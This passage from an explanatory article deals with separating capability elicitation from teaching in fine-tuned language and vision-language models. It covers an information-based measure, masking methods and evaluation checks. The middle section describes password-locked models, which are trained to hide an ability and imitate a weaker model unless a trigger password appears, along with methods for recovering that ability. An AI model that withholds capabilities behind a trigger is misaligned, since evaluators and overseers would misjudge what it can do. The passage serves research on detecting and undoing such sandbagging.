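The sum, 3.8 bits, is the amount of data needed to send the four labels to someone who has an identical copy of the model and trains it on each label as it arrives. After training, sending four new labels would still take 1.0 bit in total. The difference, 2.8 bits, is the information that the model absorbed from the training labels and can use to predict new ones. Training can go through the examples several times, but only the first pass counts towards the sum.

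A large improvement with a small EDL points to elicitation, because the model needed little information to improve. Suppose a VLM's weights already encode the gallery counts of 1,000 museums, but a badly worded question could refer to galleries, floors, entrances or buildings. If the model assigns all four readings equal probability and each leads to a different number, the first label takes 2 bits to encode and identifies the intended reading. Later labels take no further bits, so the EDL remains 2 bits however many examples follow.

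Now suppose that the model knows none of the counts and considers 16 numbers equally likely for each museum. The first label for a museum then costs 4 bits, and later labels for the same museum cost nothing. If both training and test questions pick museums at random, a formula that Donoway and colleagues derive for this kind of learning gives

EDL ≈ 1,000 × 4 × [1 − (1 + u) e⁻ᵘ], where u = number of examples / 1,000

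| Training examples | EDL, counts already known | EDL, counts unknown | EDL per example, counts unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 bits | 19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 1,000 | 2 bits | 1,057 bits | 1.06 bits |
| 2,000 | 2 bits | 2,376 bits | 1.19 bits |
| 10,000 | 2 bits | 3,998 bits | 0.40 bits |

The model that has to learn the counts eventually absorbs almost 4,000 bits. Its EDL per example rises at first, because each newly learned museum makes the test questions easier, and then falls as examples begin to repeat. For the model that already knows the counts, EDL per example falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues expect teaching and elicitation to differ in this way more generally.

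A small EDL is not enough evidence of elicitation. After 100 examples, the model that started without the counts has learned about 95 of them, but its EDL is only 19 bits because most test questions concern other museums. Its score has also hardly improved. An evaluator therefore has to compare EDL with the improvement in score and repeat the measurement with training sets of different sizes.

### What can distort the measurement

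As a check, random labels should give an EDL close to zero. If there are four equally likely labels, encoding 1,000 random ones takes about 2,000 bits before training. The model may memorise all of them, but encoding 1,000 new random labels will still take at least 2,000 bits, so the subtraction leaves nothing. A clearly positive EDL means the labels contained a pattern that carried over to new examples.

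The pattern may reflect only the answer format. If every training answer reads "The museum has 12 galleries", a model that would normally reply with a bare number gives the extra words low probability at first, but quickly learns them. This can make the EDL per example fall early, as in elicitation, even if the model has not yet learned the counts. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

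EDL also depends on the training method. With a low learning rate, the model improves slowly, so more labels remain surprising during the first pass and the EDL can be higher even if the final model is the same. A poorly chosen learning rate could therefore make elicitation look like teaching, so comparisons between models need the same training procedure.

An average over all test questions can hide what fine-tuning taught about rare subjects. If a new rule saves 1 bit on 5% of questions, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. If most test questions are about famous museums, a VLM could learn a good deal about provincial ones without much effect on its EDL. Testing the rare subjects separately would reveal this.

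Donoway and colleagues also stress that EDL measures how much a model's predictions improve, not whether it understands. A model that has picked up a shortcut in the training data can have the same EDL as one that has learned the intended skill.

### The companion experiments

The paper by Donoway and colleagues presents theory and simple mathematical models, and summarises experiments from a companion paper. The experiments tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited an existing capability, but rose at first when it taught a new one. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero.

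In the most informative experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then trained it on a target task that needed the skill. Training on the target task now looked like elicitation and required about 10 to 100 times less information than it had without the skill. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different tasks, because the researchers had supplied the missing knowledge.

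*Bits That Count* reports similar results on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. A few bits from a single example often brought out a large part of a model's maximum performance.

The companion experiments also measured how much information the trained parameters can absorb before methods such as LoRA perform worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when training elicited a capability and more than 1 bit when it taught one. If the teaching limit also applied to soft prompts, 40,960 trained numbers could absorb over 40,000 bits, ten times what the 1,000 gallery counts require. A small number of trained parameters is therefore only weak evidence that a capability was elicited rather than taught.

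*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests looking at how performance changes with the number of trained parameters. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits this relationship across tasks and model families. The paper describes the approach only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

The models named in the summary of the companion experiments process only text, so applying EDL to VLMs would be new. The size of a training set gives a rough upper limit on EDL. A model that guesses evenly among four options needs 2 bits per label, so the 1,000 shape-matching training examples supplied at most about 2,000 bits. The limit is about 13 million bits for the projector training, which used 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes, or about 10 bits per label. The actual values could be much lower, and calculating them would require the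 losses from the first pass through the data and the final test loss.

### Language models trained to withhold an ability

Another approach is to hide an ability on purpose and see which methods recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

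One can distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. By this definition, it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might reveal it.

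The researchers locked models on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the first three, which require longer answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information about how it should answer than a whole solution does.

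Fine-tuning on one category of problems also usually restored the ability in other categories, in some cases even when each category had its own password. Demonstrations in one subject are unlikely to have taught the model another, so this is a useful sign of elicitation. However, demonstrations from a new domain that the researchers had not locked worked poorly.

When a weaker model, Llama-7B, wrote the demonstrations, the locked models surpassed Llama-7B but often stayed well below their own performance with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality did not close the gap. Poor results after fine-tuning can therefore come from poor training answers rather than a missing capability.

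Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes answers and training favours the correct ones. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated the weak Pythia-1B, because the model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

A password lock may be easier to undo than a natural failure. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. They therefore also trained small transformers from scratch to apply simple functions to a list of digits, with the lock already in the training data. Unlocking these took 2 to 4 times as many examples, which was still not very many. They caution that naturally hidden capabilities may depend on context in more complicated ways and may be harder to bring out.

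*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) also used password-protected models to compare elicitation methods. Fine-tuning worked best, examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and adding a computed direction to the model's internal vectors was ineffective.

### Image generators that prompts could not yet control

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found hidden abilities that nobody had deliberately put there. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the generators could produce a small blue circle, a combination missing from the training pictures. The prompt gave the desired size and colour as numbers, and a classifier checked the result.

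Early in training, a generator prompted for the new combination, small blue circles, produced something closer to one of the familiar combinations. Its outputs later shifted quite suddenly towards the correct one. Around that time, the researchers could get the generator to produce small blue circles by changing its internal vectors, although the ordinary prompt did not yet work. The prompt worked after further training.

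Park and colleagues define a capability by what the model can produce, regardless of the method used to bring it out. The generator therefore had the capability at the turning point under their definition, but not under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, unless some other reasonable prompt would have worked. Two evaluators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether later training elicited the capability or taught it.

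Internal interventions need controls of their own. If a researcher copies in vectors from a run that already contains the answer, the answer may come from those vectors. The evidence is stronger when the same systematic change works for many prompts. The generators were small and the pictures simple, so the experiment shows that this kind of hidden capability can exist, but not how common it is in large VLMs.

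### Does masking weights count as elicitation?

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, adapt VLMs by weakening some of their existing connections. They multiply each selected weight W by a learned mask value M between 0 and 1:

new weight = W × M, where M = 1 / (1 + exp(−S / T))

Training changes only the score S, not the temperature T. With T = 2.3 and an initial score of 7, M is 0.95, so a weight of 0.80 is initially scaled to 0.76. If training lowers the score to −2.3, M falls to 0.27 and the scaled weight to 0.22. A mask can shrink a weight almost to zero but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign.

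The researchers put masks on the projector and the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. These are their results for a VLM built on the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Training | GQA (questions about photographs) | POPE (is an object present?) | ScienceQA (questions with pictures) | TextVQA (text in photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 49.9% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| P-Tuning v2 (learned vectors at every layer) | 52.8% | 84.1% | 54.2% | 42.4% |
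| LoRA | 55.6% | 86.9% | 58.6% | 45.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 58.3% | 86.1% | 58.9% | 48.2% |
| Masks | 59.5% | 87.0% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Masks scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on all four tests, and they also did so with language models of up to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as eliciting knowledge without adding any. Masks can only weaken the original connections, so they can produce only some of the models that full fine-tuning can, which supports this description.

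However, the masks were trained on the same labelled data as full fine-tuning, and up to 73% of the model's parameters had their own score, which is about 365 million adjustable numbers in a model with 500 million parameters. Even a mask that can only switch weights off can store a lot of information. In another version of the method, the researchers switched off 0.05% of the weights, and the model scored 59.1% on GQA. If the choice was among 365 million weights, specifying which ones to switch off takes about 2 million bits, enough to store the 1,000 gallery counts hundreds of times over.

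The researchers also compared these masks with standard pruning, which removed the same share of weights without regard to the task, followed by further training. The learned masks did better, by 0.9 points on GQA. This suggests that the choice of weights mattered, but the labelled data guided that choice, so the masks could have taught the model something.

Part of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format. ScienceQA is a multiple-choice test, and the score of 3.2% before fine-tuning is far below guessing, so the model must often have failed to give an acceptable answer. On GQA, P-Tuning v2, which trains added vectors and leaves the original weights unchanged, achieved about 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. This is consistent with format and existing abilities explaining much of the gain, but the added vectors could also have stored patterns from the training data.

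Mask fine-tuning shows that weakened versions of the original connections are enough for these tasks. To test whether it mainly elicits capabilities, researchers could measure its EDL, or train masks on a language model with random weights to see how much a model can learn through masking alone.

### Before reporting that a VLM lacks a capability

Published guidance on elicitation mostly comes from AI safety research, where evaluators want to know whether a model could do something dangerous. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. Evaluators can prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to assist without refusing, and give it suitable tools, or they can fine-tune the model for the task by training a soft prompt, an internal layer or any other part.

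For a VLM, the experiments above and in earlier sections suggest these controls:

1. **Test several prompts.** Vary the wording, allow the model to reason before it answers, and supply the subject's name to check whether the model has the fact.
2. **Fine-tune on good demonstrations.** Check that the answers are correct and increase the number of examples until the score levels off. Try both soft prompts and weight changes, with more than one learning rate. For soft prompts, also vary the position and the starting values.
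3. **Test the method on a known hidden ability.** Train a copy of the VLM to withhold a similar visual skill and see whether the same procedure restores it. If it doesn't, its failure on the original question says little.
4. **Measure how much the method teaches.** Repeat the training with shuffled labels and blank images, and on a model that never learned the skill. Test on subjects that are absent from the training examples.
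5. **Probe each stage.** Apply the same kind of probe to the vision encoder, the projector and the language model, with a control task at each stage. If the probe finds nothing, repeat the test with more examples and with a probe that reads individual image patches.

The third control matters most when fine-tuning fails, and the fourth when it succeeds. Suppose fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations raises a VLM's score on a matching task from 25% to 80%. If the same training raises a model without the skill to 75%, the original VLM may well have lacked the skill too. If the model without the skill stays at 30% and the two models are otherwise similar, it is more likely that the original VLM already had the skill.

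The distinction matters most for closed models, which most outside users can prompt but not train. Anyone can train an open model, so an evaluator should also report how many examples and how much computing power a given score required, even if the model probably lacked the capability before fine-tuning.

A negative result is easier to interpret if researchers state the methods they used and the limits of those methods. For example, others can check and improve on "The model did not exceed 30% with 20 prompts or after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples." The conclusion can change as methods improve. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes elicited new capabilities from models long after their release.
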